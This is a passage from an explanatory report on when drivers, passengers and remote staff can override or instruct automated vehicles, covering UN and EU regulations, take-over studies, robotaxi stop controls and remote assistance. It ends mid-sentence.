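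- **Threshold of 2 N·m:** the threshold is two standard deviations from both means, so about 2.3% of accidental touches count as overrides and about 2.3% of deliberate pushes fall short.

Accidental touches and deliberate pushes probably aren't equally common. If they were, the lower threshold would look better. But with 1,000 accidental touches for every 100 deliberate pushes, the 3 N·m threshold gives about one false override and nine missed pushes, while the 2 N·m threshold gives about 23 false overrides and two missed pushes.

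If the car misses a driver's attempt to take over, the delay may be only a fraction of a second, because the driver will usually push harder. A false override, however, can leave a car on a motorway with nobody steering. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car that leaves automated lane keeping may not automatically switch to a lesser system that keeps steering. It may withdraw its steering support gradually, and emergency braking must stay on.

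This is a reason to set a high threshold when the driver is looking at a screen and a low one when the driver is looking at the road. Requiring a sustained push also helps, since a knock from a knee is brief. But at 100 km/h, the vehicle travels about 8 metres in every 0.3 seconds of waiting.

### When the car may resist the driver

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but under the clauses that follow, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any control if it detects an imminent collision risk due to that input. A risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the crash. For a car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent at about 77 metres.

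If someone presses the off switch during an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the risk has gone. The manufacturer may also design a different override strategy for use after a severe failure, but it must declare this strategy and the testers must assess it.

In May 2026 Britain proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction to UN Regulation No. 157, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). "Deactivate" wouldn't be quite accurate either, given the possible delay. Another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would remove lane-keeping systems from No. 157 if they are approved under the new UN rules for automated driving.

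In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, reducing the driver's input is soft protection and suppressing it is hard protection. The regulation allows both. The case for them is strong when a drowsy driver steers towards a lorry. They are worrying when a driver swerves to avoid a pedestrian the sensors have missed and steers towards a car they have detected. The system then detects only the danger the driver appears to be causing, and may hold the wheel straight. The regulation does not require manufacturers to use suppression.

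The rules for driver assistance give the driver more power, which fits the rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed authority. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible for everything. It gives the driver's input priority and limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, which is about 9.5 N·m of torque on a wheel with a 19 cm radius.

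### What the road-traffic treaty requires

International law once more or less guaranteed the driver an override, and people sometimes say it still does. Article 8 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the Vienna Convention, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and every driver to "at all times be able to control" it. The article doesn't mention override, but a system the driver couldn't override was hard to reconcile with it.

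Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria proposed adding a new paragraph, 5 *bis*, to the Convention on Road Traffic, and the UN circulated it in 2014. Under the English text in *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016), published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, a vehicle system satisfies the duty of control if it meets the UN's technical rules for vehicles or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The change took effect on 23 March 2016, as Bodyshop Magazine's *Automated driving rules change* (2016) reported.

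Since 2016, the convention has required an override or an off switch only for systems that don't meet the UN's technical rules. Lane-keeping systems that comply with UN Regulation No. 157 do meet them, which seems to be why the regulation can let a car suppress a driver's input without breaching the convention.

Paragraph 5 *bis* assumed that there was a driver, but Article 34 *bis* later dropped that assumption. Eight governments put the article forward in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), and it entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021). The ADS must comply with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how it operates. The article does not cover override, and it applies only within the territory of the country whose rules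 the ADS meets.

The UK government (2021) saw the amendment as only a clarification, because it considered the treaty already flexible enough for automated vehicles. Either way, each country can now decide for itself whether to require an override in driverless vehicles.

### How quickly and how well people take over

An override is useful only if the driver can use it in time. Researchers have mostly studied the related question of how long people take to respond when the car signals them to take over.

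*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment. Participants worked on a memory task in a simulator at Delft University of Technology while the simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. Between 30 and 60 seconds after automated driving began, when a collision was seven seconds (about 194 metres) ahead, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" Each participant went through this nine times.

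*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 mean or median take-over times from 129 studies, almost all done in simulators. The average was 2.72 seconds, and study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

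People took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the warning made a sound or vibrated. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down. Age had no consistent effect. People were also faster if they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment, so laboratory figures may underestimate how long a commuter who hasn't had a warning for a month would take.

The average also hides differences in how much time drivers had, and drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe found mean take-over times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when drivers had 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds available. So a slow take-over may mean that the driver saw no need to hurry. One of the longest averages, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment that warned drivers with a 60-second countdown.

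Drivers who are unusually slow to take over matter more for safety than the average take-over time. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and report that take-over times are usually skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than the mean. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) noted that the meta-analysis used averages, although collisions come from the outliers. They added that it measured how soon people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

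The usual definition of take-over time makes that second limitation serious. In the 2026 review, take-over time ends at the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the wheel slightly or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, so jerking the wheel in panic after one second counts as an excellent take-over time.

Takeover speed and quality seem to depend on somewhat different things. In a simulator study, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflex reactions. But spare mental capacity had more effect overall on how well they took over, judged by their own ratings and the car's path. This is difficult for designers because a camera can check where a driver is looking much more easily than how much attention the driver has to spare.

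Giving drivers more time to take over helps up to a point. In their review, Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which results improve once the time available exceeds what the driver needs and get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour setting the time limit to the predicted time a particular driver will need in a particular situation, plus a buffer. The idea is sensible, but it depends on a good prediction, and they say it needs further study.

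Given this evidence, the timing in No. 157 looks reasonable for an average driver but tight for a slow one. A transition demand must escalate within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded 10 seconds after the demand started, the car may begin its minimal risk manoeuvre, or sooner after a severe failure. The system keeps driving in the meantime, so a slow driver has a fallback.

Some real cars have given far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study, tested two vehicles in situations that exceeded what their systems could handle. When they left their lane, the warnings came about half a second beforehand. Hardly anyone can respond that quickly, so a driver would have to be watching the road already.

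These studies are less informative about drivers who override the car without any warning. Those drivers have to notice the problem first, so someone who isn't watching the road would probably need longer than the drivers in the experiments did. Override therefore looks most useful for problems that develop slowly, such as worsening fog or a lane that is about to close. It is a poor defence against a child running into the road, unless the driver is already looking.

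### Mode confusion

Mode confusion means being wrong about whether the driver or the system is in control. A driver may believe the system is steering when it has switched off, leaving nobody steering. Or the driver may believe they are in control while the system is still active, and be startled when the car behaves unexpectedly.

Pilots have in effect overridden automation without knowing it, with fatal results. In 2013 the crew of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco expected the automatic throttle to hold their speed, but one of the pilots had unintentionally disabled that function. The aircraft slowed too much and struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

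A partial override in a car could cause similar trouble. Under No. 157, if a driver with both hands off the wheel brakes harder than the lane-keeping system, the system yields control of speed and issues a transition demand but keeps steering. This is safer than leaving the car unsteered, but the driver now controls only the speed and has to learn that from a warning. The driver may assume that everything is off, because touching the brake usually cancels ordinary cruise control.

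The risk is greater in a car with both driver assistance and an ADS, because the driver must watch the road when using driver assistance but not when using the ADS. Regulation No. 171 requires designers to avoid mode confusion between systems and to make the assistance system's status display clearly different from that of any ADS. The regulation also warns in its introduction that better assistance leads people to supervise less and even to mistake it for full automation. If so, improving assistance systems could make mode confusion more common.

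### Britain's user-in-charge

The role of user-in-charge comes from the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), whose recommendations preceded the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The commissions proposed that the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road while the car drives itself, but must respond to a transition demand.

They set three conditions for the transition demand. It must use clear signals that reach more than one sense, it must give the person enough time to understand the situation, and the vehicle must limit the danger if the person fails to take over, at least by coming to a controlled stop. A feature doesn't count as self-driving if it relies on the user-in-charge to notice something outside, such as an emergency vehicle or a minor collision, without a transition demand.

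A motor-industry group raised the case of a small fire inside the car, which might not affect the ADS at first. The commissions agreed that the person should respond, but said that dealing with a fire is not part of the driving task. The user-in-charge is therefore a decider, in Koopman's terms, and not a supervisor. Someone who ignores a transition demand could still again have a driver's legal obligations.

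The commissions recommended that it should initially be an offence for a user-in-charge to sleep, use a handheld phone, or watch a screen that doesn't cut out when the demand to take over begins. The take-over evidence supports the rule on phones in particular.

Under this scheme, the user-in-charge could take over unprompted but would have no duty to look for reasons to do so. Some respondents to the commissions' consultation worried about needless or thoughtless interventions and favoured an "offer and confirm" procedure for transition demands. The commissions recommended that both UN and British approval rules include safeguards against unwitting take-overs, such as gaze checks and steering thresholds.

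### Switching only at a standstill

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles avoids handovers on the move. It allows a "dual mode" vehicle, which has a driver's seat and both manual and fully automated modes, to switch between them only when stationary. This means nobody has to take over within seconds at high speed, and the stop makes it clearer who is about to drive.

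The drawback is that the person in the driver's seat can't take over in time to avoid a crash. Under the regulation, occupants can instead request a minimal risk manoeuvre while the vehicle is moving in automated mode. If disengaged people are as slow to respond as the experiments suggest, the loss is probably small, though someone who happens to be watching the road does lose a chance to prevent a crash.

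Other fully automated vehicles may offer manual driving for maintenance or for taking over after a minimal risk manoeuvre, but only at up to 6 km/h. Unless it has failed, the ADS must keep detecting obstacles and help the driver stop. The driver may stand outside and use a remote control, but must stay within 10 metres of the vehicle and have it in direct sight. A vehicle that allows faster manual driving counts as dual mode.

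In automated valet parking, the owner typically gets out and the car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The European Commission's 2026 amendment includes a test in which someone outside the car overrides it while it is moving. The test's next step is to leave the minimal risk condition, which implies that the override has stopped the car.

In another test, somebody inside uses the driving controls while the car is parking itself. The stated purpose is to show that the person can override or deactivate the system. Yet the driving task then continues "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". A manufacturer could declare that the car stops when somebody turns the wheel, or that it ignores the wheel and carries on. The standstill rule means that a dual-mode vehicle could not simply hand over the steering.

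Other clauses narrow the choice. The car must go straight to a minimal risk condition if it recognises misuse, and a parking feature that doesn't allow occupants may operate only when no person or animal is inside. If the feature does allow occupants and a child climbs into the front and pulls at the wheel, stopping seems clearly better than driving on, given the low speed of parking. Approval authorities could insist on a stop because they set the pass and fail criteria for these tests, although the regulation doesn't explicitly require one every time someone touches the controls.

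## What passengers can order when there is no driver

In a vehicle with no driver's seat, passengers cannot take the wheel. They give instructions through a button, screen, phone app or microphone, and the ADS or someone at the company decides how to respond. European law guarantees passengers the instruction to stop but gives them no right to make the vehicle go. That seems right for most purposes, though it could leave a few people in serious trouble.

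### The right to ask for a stop

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the ADS to give occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. The Commission did not change this clause when it amended the regulation in 2026. The right belongs to "vehicle occupants" in general, so any passenger may use it, including a child. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe, and passengers must be able to leave a stationary vehicle through the doors or an emergency exit.

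Passengers can make the vehicle stop but have no formal say in when it moves again. It may do so only once the ADS's self-checks, an on-board operator (who may direct the vehicle but not drive it) or a remote intervention operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. This is odd when the passenger requested the stop, because no self-check can establish whether, for example, they still feel ill.

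If a vehicle ignores a passenger's request to stop, the passenger may find that hard to prove. The regulation lists events that the vehicle must record, including inputs from remote staff and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, with a reason where appropriate. A passenger's request is not a separate item. If the vehicle obeys, the record will show a stop and perhaps the reason for it, but the list doesn't require the vehicle to record a request it ignores.

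The manufacturer must also put instructions for occupants into an operating manual. It has to give the owner, the operators and the authorities access to the manual, but it doesn't have to show it to occupants. Another clause requires the vehicle to give occupants adequate safety information.

In California, passengers may summon an autonomous vehicle or enter a destination, but they do not engage the technology, monitor the vehicle or drive it. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a passenger as someone who "has no role in the operation" of the vehicle while the ADS is driving. The same definition applies to the state's rules on deployment.

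This apparent restriction also protects passengers. When the driver's seat is empty, California treats whoever caused the technology to engage as the operator. The definition makes it hard to argue that a rider becomes the operator by tapping a button to start the trip. If passengers do not engage the technology, the tap is presumably a request to the company's system, which then engages the technology.

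The definition doesn't mention stopping, but ending a trip early amounts to choosing a nearer destination. Since entering a destination doesn't count as "operation", it would be a stretch to say that a stop request does. Owning the car makes little difference. A registered owner or lessee is an "end user" under the definitions, but that term carries no power of command, and an owner in the back seat with no role in the driving fits the definition of a passenger.

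The new UN rules resemble the EU's on this point. Holzer reported in *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, after the June 2026 vote, that passengers in driverless vehicles without a driver's seat must at least be able to request a stop. UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force.

### From the button to the kerb

How useful a right to request a stop is depends on what the vehicle does next. *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), a short industry draft from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, describes the sequence that follows a request in a ride-hailing vehicle. It covers emergencies such as a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers or a collapsing bridge. Passengers decide what counts as an emergency, but the draft treats any other use of the control as misuse or abuse. A passenger who only wants to get out early would need a different control.

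The passenger first has to activate the stop. The consortium wants the control to be reasonably accessible and always available, but also wants to discourage people from using it by mistake or for fun. Its suggestions include warning labels, careful placement and a control that needs two motions, such as lifting a cover and then pressing. A cover meant to prevent misuse may also be hard for someone with arthritis to open. In its draft, the consortium tells developers to consider passengers who have trouble operating the control, but leaves the choice of deterrents to further research, which it says may show a need for policies like those for emergency stops on trains.

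The draft recommends that the vehicle immediately confirm a passenger's request to stop, either by slowing down or by telling the passenger that it is about to stop. Slowing down is probably better, because a frightened person can feel it without listening. Someone who gets no response may press again or try the door while the vehicle is moving. The EU regulation requires the ADS to signal to occupants and other road users that it intends to stop, for example with hazard lights.

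In the consortium's draft, the vehicle then looks for an "immediately-available" place to stop outside the flow of traffic. If there is none, it makes a controlled stop in its own lane. The EU regulation instead requires a stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. The vehicle should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure.

At that rate, the vehicle can stop from 50 km/h in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres, and from 100 km/h in about 7 seconds and 96 metres. Vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers have a lower general limit of 2.4 m/s², which they may exceed in an emergency. At that limit, a stop from 50 km/h takes 40 metres. Driving to a suitable stopping place can take much longer, almost half a minute at 50 km/h if the nearest lay-by is 400 metres ahead. The draft does not define "immediately available", so two companies could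 both follow it even if one company's vehicle stops in the lane and the other's drives on to the lay-by.

UN drafters are still working out where vehicles should stop. In September 2026 Canada proposed that the text refer to "possible vehicle resting positions", such as in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A July revision of the draft guidance dropped some provisions about the chosen stop location. The drafters postponed the question of what should happen when a stopped vehicle's location may have contributed to a collision before it moved away. This gap is important because a badly placed stop is the main danger of granting a passenger's request to stop.

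A stop is more useful if someone can find out what is wrong. If a vehicle is designed to use remote staff, the EU requires an audio and video link for occupants to call them, and cameras covering the cabin and the vehicle's surroundings. Staff must also be able to open a powered passenger door remotely.

Part of the American industry seems to have treated a call as a possible substitute for a stop. AVSC (2020), a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, recommends that every driverless fleet vehicle have a passenger-initiated emergency stop ("PES"), a "PEC", which appears to be an emergency call, or both. If PEC does mean a call, a vehicle with only a call button would follow the 2020 advice but fall short of both the 2019 draft and the EU rule. The AVSC document acknowledges that the industry had no consensus on how to balance passengers' control against unexpected outcomes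 in traffic. It supports giving passengers some control mainly because this would build public trust, but the possibility that the passenger is right is a better reason.

The 2019 draft suggests warning passengers about vehicles passing close by once their own has stopped. The vehicle could stay put until someone, such as the fleet operator, authorises it to continue, and it should be able to hold its position without power if the stop may be long. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left open whether a passenger should be able to cancel an emergency stop. The answer seems to depend on who else is in the car. A lone passenger who pressed the wrong button should probably be able to cancel. But the control exists partly for violence between passengers, and letting anyone on board cancel the stop would let an attacker cancel it.

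### Stop controls in robotaxis, and when they fell short

Robotaxi companies offer versions of these controls. Waymo riders can use the app or a screen in the car to ask the vehicle to pull over, and it then looks for a place to stop. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so its riders depend entirely on cabin controls, the app and support staff. When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat, and the screen offered separate commands for pulling over and stopping in the lane.

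Two commands let the person choose between stopping in the lane and driving for another half minute to reach a safer place to get out. With a single button, the ADS has to infer that choice. The drawback is that "stop in lane" is dangerous to offer someone who doesn't understand it. Tesla's employee was close to being a designated occupant, with a known seat and a job to do, so giving that person the lane stop is much easier to justify than giving it to whoever booked the ride.

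The best-known complaint from a passenger who couldn't stop a robotaxi came from Mike Johns, whose Waymo circled a car park in Arizona in December 2024 on his way to the airport. Johns phoned support and asked the agent to stop the car, but the agent didn't manage to do it right away. Waymo put the delay at about five minutes. The incident is decent evidence that a support line is a poor substitute for a stop control, since the agent may not be able to do what the passenger asks. It is much weaker evidence that stop buttons fail, because the video that made the case famous shows a phone call, not a stop button failing.

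In another case in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. She needed the car to leave, but it stayed stopped because the men were in its way.

Anecdotes like these show that failures can happen, but not how often. Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week by 2025, so a handful of viral videos could mean that failures are very rare, or that they are more common but most passengers who can't stop a vehicle never film it. To find out, a regulator would need to know how many times passengers asked the vehicle to stop and how long it took to stop each time. The EU's list of recorded events leaves out these requests, which would make even this simple calculation difficult.

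### Why an order to go is harder to grant

Passengers have a better claim to refuse risk than to impose it on others. Stopping by mistake also does less harm than going by mistake, and a simple model quantifies the difference.

Let p be the chance that the passenger is right about the danger. If the passenger is right, obeying avoids an amount of harm B. If the passenger is wrong, obeying causes an amount of harm C. Obeying does more good than harm on average when

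p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that B is 100 units of harm in every case. The values of C below are invented for illustration.

- For a stop at an empty kerb, C is 1, so the vehicle should obey if the passenger has more than about a 1% chance of being right.
- For a stop in a motorway lane, C is 50, and the passenger needs a better than 33% chance of being right.
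- For an order to push past people blocking the road, C is 100, and the passenger needs a better than 50% chance of being right. The real bar is higher, because even a justified order could injure somebody.

Most passengers would meet a 1% threshold, so the vehicle can pull up at the kerb without asking why. The vehicle needs evidence before it obeys an order to push through people, and the passenger may not have time to wait while it gathers that evidence.

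The ADS is also better able to carry out an order to stop than most orders to go, because it must already be able to stop by itself. A passenger is most likely to order the vehicle to go when the ADS is keeping it stopped, perhaps because it can't find a clear path or because conditions have gone beyond what its designers planned for, and driving in those situations is what the ADS is least likely to do well.

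A vehicle should refuse some stop requests, such as a request to stop on a level crossing or in a flooding underpass. Some orders to keep going, on the other hand, add almost no risk. If a passenger sees a violent former partner waiting at the drop-off point and says "don't stop here", the ADS only has to drive to a new destination on an open road, which it can already do. It makes sense to grant that order at once, like most stop requests. Orders deserve suspicion when they require the vehicle to do something the ADS has judged unsafe.

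### Hard cases

Koopman (2022), in *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle*, collected situations in which a passenger might reasonably want to overrule the vehicle, and doubted that anyone could weigh every possible reason in advance. Koopman notes that human drivers may make these choices as long as they accept the responsibility. A robotaxi may have nobody on board who can accept it.

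A cabin fire is the strongest reason for an emergency stop, and the rules mostly cover it. The passenger presses the button, the vehicle stops, and the passenger gets out. However, the EU regulation requires the ADS to choose the safest place to stop given the traffic and the road, and does not mention the state of the cabin. Driving another half minute to a lay-by is sensible if the passenger feels sick, but could be fatal if the cabin is full of smoke. The 2019 draft's fallback of stopping in the lane works better here. Smoke detectors would also help, and the consortium noted that a vehicle with suitable cabin sensors might begin such a stop without anyone pressing the button.

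Under European law, the doors unlock automatically only if it is safe, but the duty to provide a way out of a stationary vehicle has no such condition. This difference matters in a fire. The sensible reading is that the ADS may delay unlocking the doors beside moving traffic, but passengers must still be able to let themselves out. The law therefore comes close to letting passengers decide whether to leave once the vehicle has stopped in an emergency.

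A stop request is useless or worse when a threatening person is outside, because the passenger needs the doors to stay shut and the vehicle to leave. A passenger who panics and presses the emergency button could hold the vehicle in place and perhaps unlock the doors for the attacker. The safety condition should prevent the unlocking, but only if the ADS or a staff member detects the threat.

The EU regulation forbids the ADS to put the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside. That seems sensible, because the ADS may be unable to tell a robber from a drunk who has wandered into the road. The rule prevents the vehicle from driving at an attacker because a passenger tells it to, but it doesn't rule out reversing, or steering around the person if there is room. A vehicle that looked for such a path when a passenger reported a threat would have helped the woman in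 San Francisco more than one that waited. It wouldn't help a passenger whose car is boxed in, whereas a human driver in that position could still drive at the attacker.

Koopman's wildfire case is the strongest argument against always treating a stop as the safe choice. A wildfire is about to burn a town, and a passenger there would rather risk driving through heavy smoke, which the vehicle's makers never intended it to do. Under the EU regulation, an automated driving system must stop when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for), and it may not set off again until the cause has gone. An operator may ask it to move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h, a speed at which driving 5 km out of town would take 50 minutes.

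Designers wrongly compare driving through smoke with stopping on an ordinary day, when stopping is nearly harmless. If driving through the smoke carried a 2% risk of death and staying carried a 10% risk (both numbers are invented), the passenger would be right to want to go, even though 2% would be an unacceptable risk for a normal trip. Other people also have a stake, because a robotaxi that crashes or stops halfway could block the only road out.

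Letting each passenger decide whether to drive through smoke would be risky, because they don't know how well the sensors work in it. But the EU regulation lets the manufacturer set the boundaries of the operational design domain, so a manufacturer could test slow driving in smoke beforehand and include it for evacuations only. Passengers could then choose to leave under conditions the ADS can handle, at least to some extent. This seems much better than an override that sends the vehicle into untested conditions.

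An eight-year-old riding alone may not understand the danger or the button. Koopman thinks such a child probably shouldn't be able to leave a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to skip school. But a 14-year-old might be mature enough to demand a stop before the vehicle drives into flood water, or to get a younger sibling out of a smoke-filled cabin. Any age limit will look arbitrary at the boundary, as in Koopman's example of a passenger who turns 18 tomorrow.

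The problem is easier if we separate stopping, getting out and changing the destination. When a child asks to stop, the vehicle can pull over at a quiet kerb and connect the child to an adult, which does little harm even if the child only wanted to avoid school. Getting out is more dangerous, so the vehicle could keep its doors closed until the adult has answered, with an emergency release in case of fire. A change of destination can wait for whoever booked the trip to decide. To ride alone, a child therefore needs to know how to stop the vehicle and get out of it, and an operator that can't count on this has good reason to require an adult on board.

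A drunk adult may have worse judgment than a sober teenager, but being drunk is a good reason to take a robotaxi. Koopman asks whether the vehicle should disable overrides for drunk passengers, or whether it should be illegal to ride drunk in a vehicle that has them. Both options look bad, because a ban would push some people back into driving, and a vehicle that tried to detect drunkenness might disable the stop button for someone whose speech is slurred by a stroke. It's better to give every passenger only the powers that would be acceptable to give a drunk one. Passengers could then ask the vehicle to pull over, with the ADS choosing the place, but they couldn't order it to pull out into traffic, which even most sober passengers shouldn't be able to do.

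Koopman's most ordinary example, which may also be the most common in practice, is a passenger who wants to get out while the vehicle is waiting at a red light. In a taxi, people just open the door. The EU's requirement to provide an exit applies in an emergency, so it doesn't clearly cover someone who has spotted a friend on the pavement. A short delay while the vehicle checks for a passing cyclist is reasonable, but a company would need a far better reason than convenience to keep a competent adult inside until the end of the trip.

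Koopman doubts that staff could settle all of these cases by phone, because they are expensive and a queue of callers could delay an urgent decision. Calls would also surge during a natural disaster or on New Year's Eve. The vehicle should therefore grant simple requests by itself and leave the staff free for the ones that need judgement.

### Choosing and recognising a designated occupant

So far every occupant has had the same powers. To give one person more, the vehicle has to identify that person. The EU's definition of an on-board operator doesn't specify an age, licence, training or seat, so manufacturers, operators and national law largely determine these requirements. Each of the obvious methods of identifying the person establishes something slightly different.

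| Way of recognising the person | What it establishes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Who booked the trip | A parent or employer may have booked it from elsewhere |
| Seat | Who can reach a particular control | People swap seats, and sitting somewhere doesn't make them competent |
| Staff badge, code or other credential | Who has been given the job | Its holder may lend it or lose it |
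| Age | Roughly how mature someone is | The vehicle may not be able to check it, and any cut-off is crude |
| Driving licence | Who has passed a driving test | It tests a skill the role may not use |

A driving licence is probably the worst test of whether a passenger may give the vehicle orders, though it is the most tempting. It makes sense for someone who may have to drive, like Britain's user-in-charge. But Koopman argues that requiring a qualified driver on board undermines much of the benefit for people who can't drive. A blind adult can decide where to go and when to stop. Koopman also raises the idea of a "rider license", meaning training in the override controls, which would at least test the relevant skill. That would be a lot to ask of someone taking a ten-minute ride, but it could suit teenagers who travel alone every day.

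Which passenger the vehicle should obey depends on the order. It should make an emergency stop without checking who asked, because checking takes time and the person who needs the stop may have the least authority. If only the account holder could stop the vehicle, a passenger whom the account holder was assaulting could not. For changes of destination, the account holder is a sensible default, since that person arranged the trip and may be a parent sending a child to school. But any other adult should still be able to ask for a stop and get out, and the remaining passengers can then carry on.

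Whoever confirms a manoeuvre needs to have looked at the road and to know what the ADS does badly, so a credential for trained staff is a better basis for this authority than holding the account or sitting in a particular seat. Recognising the attendant by camera might be more secure than using a badge, but it would mean collecting data about everyone's face.

Giving every passenger equal power to stop the vehicle causes more disruption when the vehicle is shared. If each passenger makes a mistaken stop request on one trip in 1,000, a shuttle with eight passengers will get about eight such requests per 1,000 trips, and each one will delay seven other people. Ordinary buses deal with this by having a bell for requesting the next stop and a separate emergency control, and a driverless shuttle could do the same. An attendant could also handle the ordinary requests, while every passenger keeps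 access to the emergency stop.

Patents describe more elaborate schemes, in which the vehicle recognises several occupants and gives one person's preferences priority over another's. Companies patent many things they never build, so a patent does not show that a system is in use. Nor does the applicant have to show that the ranking is a good one. Putting the account holder first may work well for choosing the music or the route, but still be dangerous if it also governs who can stop the car.

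## Instructions from remote staff

Remote staff can advise the automated driving system while it drives, or drive the vehicle themselves over a data link. Most American operators say that their staff only give advice, which is largely true. But a robotaxi has driven past a stopped school bus because staff gave it wrong advice, and robotaxis have stood at junctions during a blackout because staff were slow to advise them.

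### Remote assistance and remote driving

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's 2026 rules, distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers by what they do. A remote assistant gives information or advice to help the vehicle continue in a situation it can't manage, alerts the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, or gives it a new goal or task. A remote driver performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

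The word "part" makes remote driving a broad category, so someone who only works the brake from an office is a remote driver even if the ADS does all the steering. The definition of a remote assistant is also broad, because it covers a person who is "not physically located in the driver's seat". Read literally, it could include an attendant in the back of a shuttle who advises the vehicle to go round a parked van. The rules probably don't intend this, since their wider term, "remote operations support", refers to a remotely located human.

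The European Commission's 2022 definitions include a remote intervention operator but no remote driver. This operator has the on-board operator's powers when it is safe to use them, but the automated driving system (ADS) must do all the driving.

A remote operator who isn't allowed to drive a vehicle can still override its ADS on a manoeuvre. *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding methodology paper from the French Ministry for Transportation, describes remote instructions that can override what the ADS was doing while the ADS still performs the whole driving task. French law lets authorised remote staff instruct a vehicle to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, and requires them to hold a driving licence for that category of vehicle. The EU's approval tests also include scenarios in which the remote operator overrides the ADS. So even when a company says its ADS is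 always driving, we don't know whether the ADS can reject an instruction.

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, and send the data the supervisor needs to judge it. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre but need not watch the whole trip. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition. A separate ordinance covers remote driving and took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It applies to a person who drives from a control station, so it doesn't make technical supervisors drivers.

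### One request from start to finish

Most of the public detail about remote assistance in the United States comes from seven companies' replies to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a driverless-truck company's reply, gives the standard account, in which staff make suggestions and the vehicle acts on one only if it can find a safe way to do so.

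Remote staff can give a vehicle the wrong answer, as happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo stopped near a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there were no crashes.

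The vehicle normally initiates contact with remote staff. Waymo told Markey that its ADS requests help when it detects an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and that software matches each request to an assistant with the right certification. Tesla also uses software to assign vehicles to its staff, who can't connect to one at will. In Koopman's terms, these assistants are deciders, with no duty to spot a problem that the vehicle has missed.

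The remote assistant then reviews the data the vehicle sends. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the automated driving system (ADS) detects and see its planned actions. Motional's staff receive feeds from the outside cameras and sensors but no cabin video or audio, so they could approve a path without knowing that the passenger is shouting at the car to stay where it is. The EU's requirement for cabin cameras avoids this problem.

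Remote staff can do more than answer "yes" or "no". A Motional assistant can approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. Tesla's staff can also move a vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination, reboot its systems, and lock or unlock its doors.

The vehicle then checks the remote assistant's reply. In an example from Waymo, an assistant suggested a path, and the vehicle waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, but the Austin case gives reason to doubt that assurance.

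It's easy to see how such a check could catch a cyclist and miss a wrong answer about a bus. The sensors can detect a cyclist whatever the assistant thinks. But if the vehicle asks whether the signals are active because it can't tell, it has little with which to contradict the answer. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time (both numbers are invented). After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is

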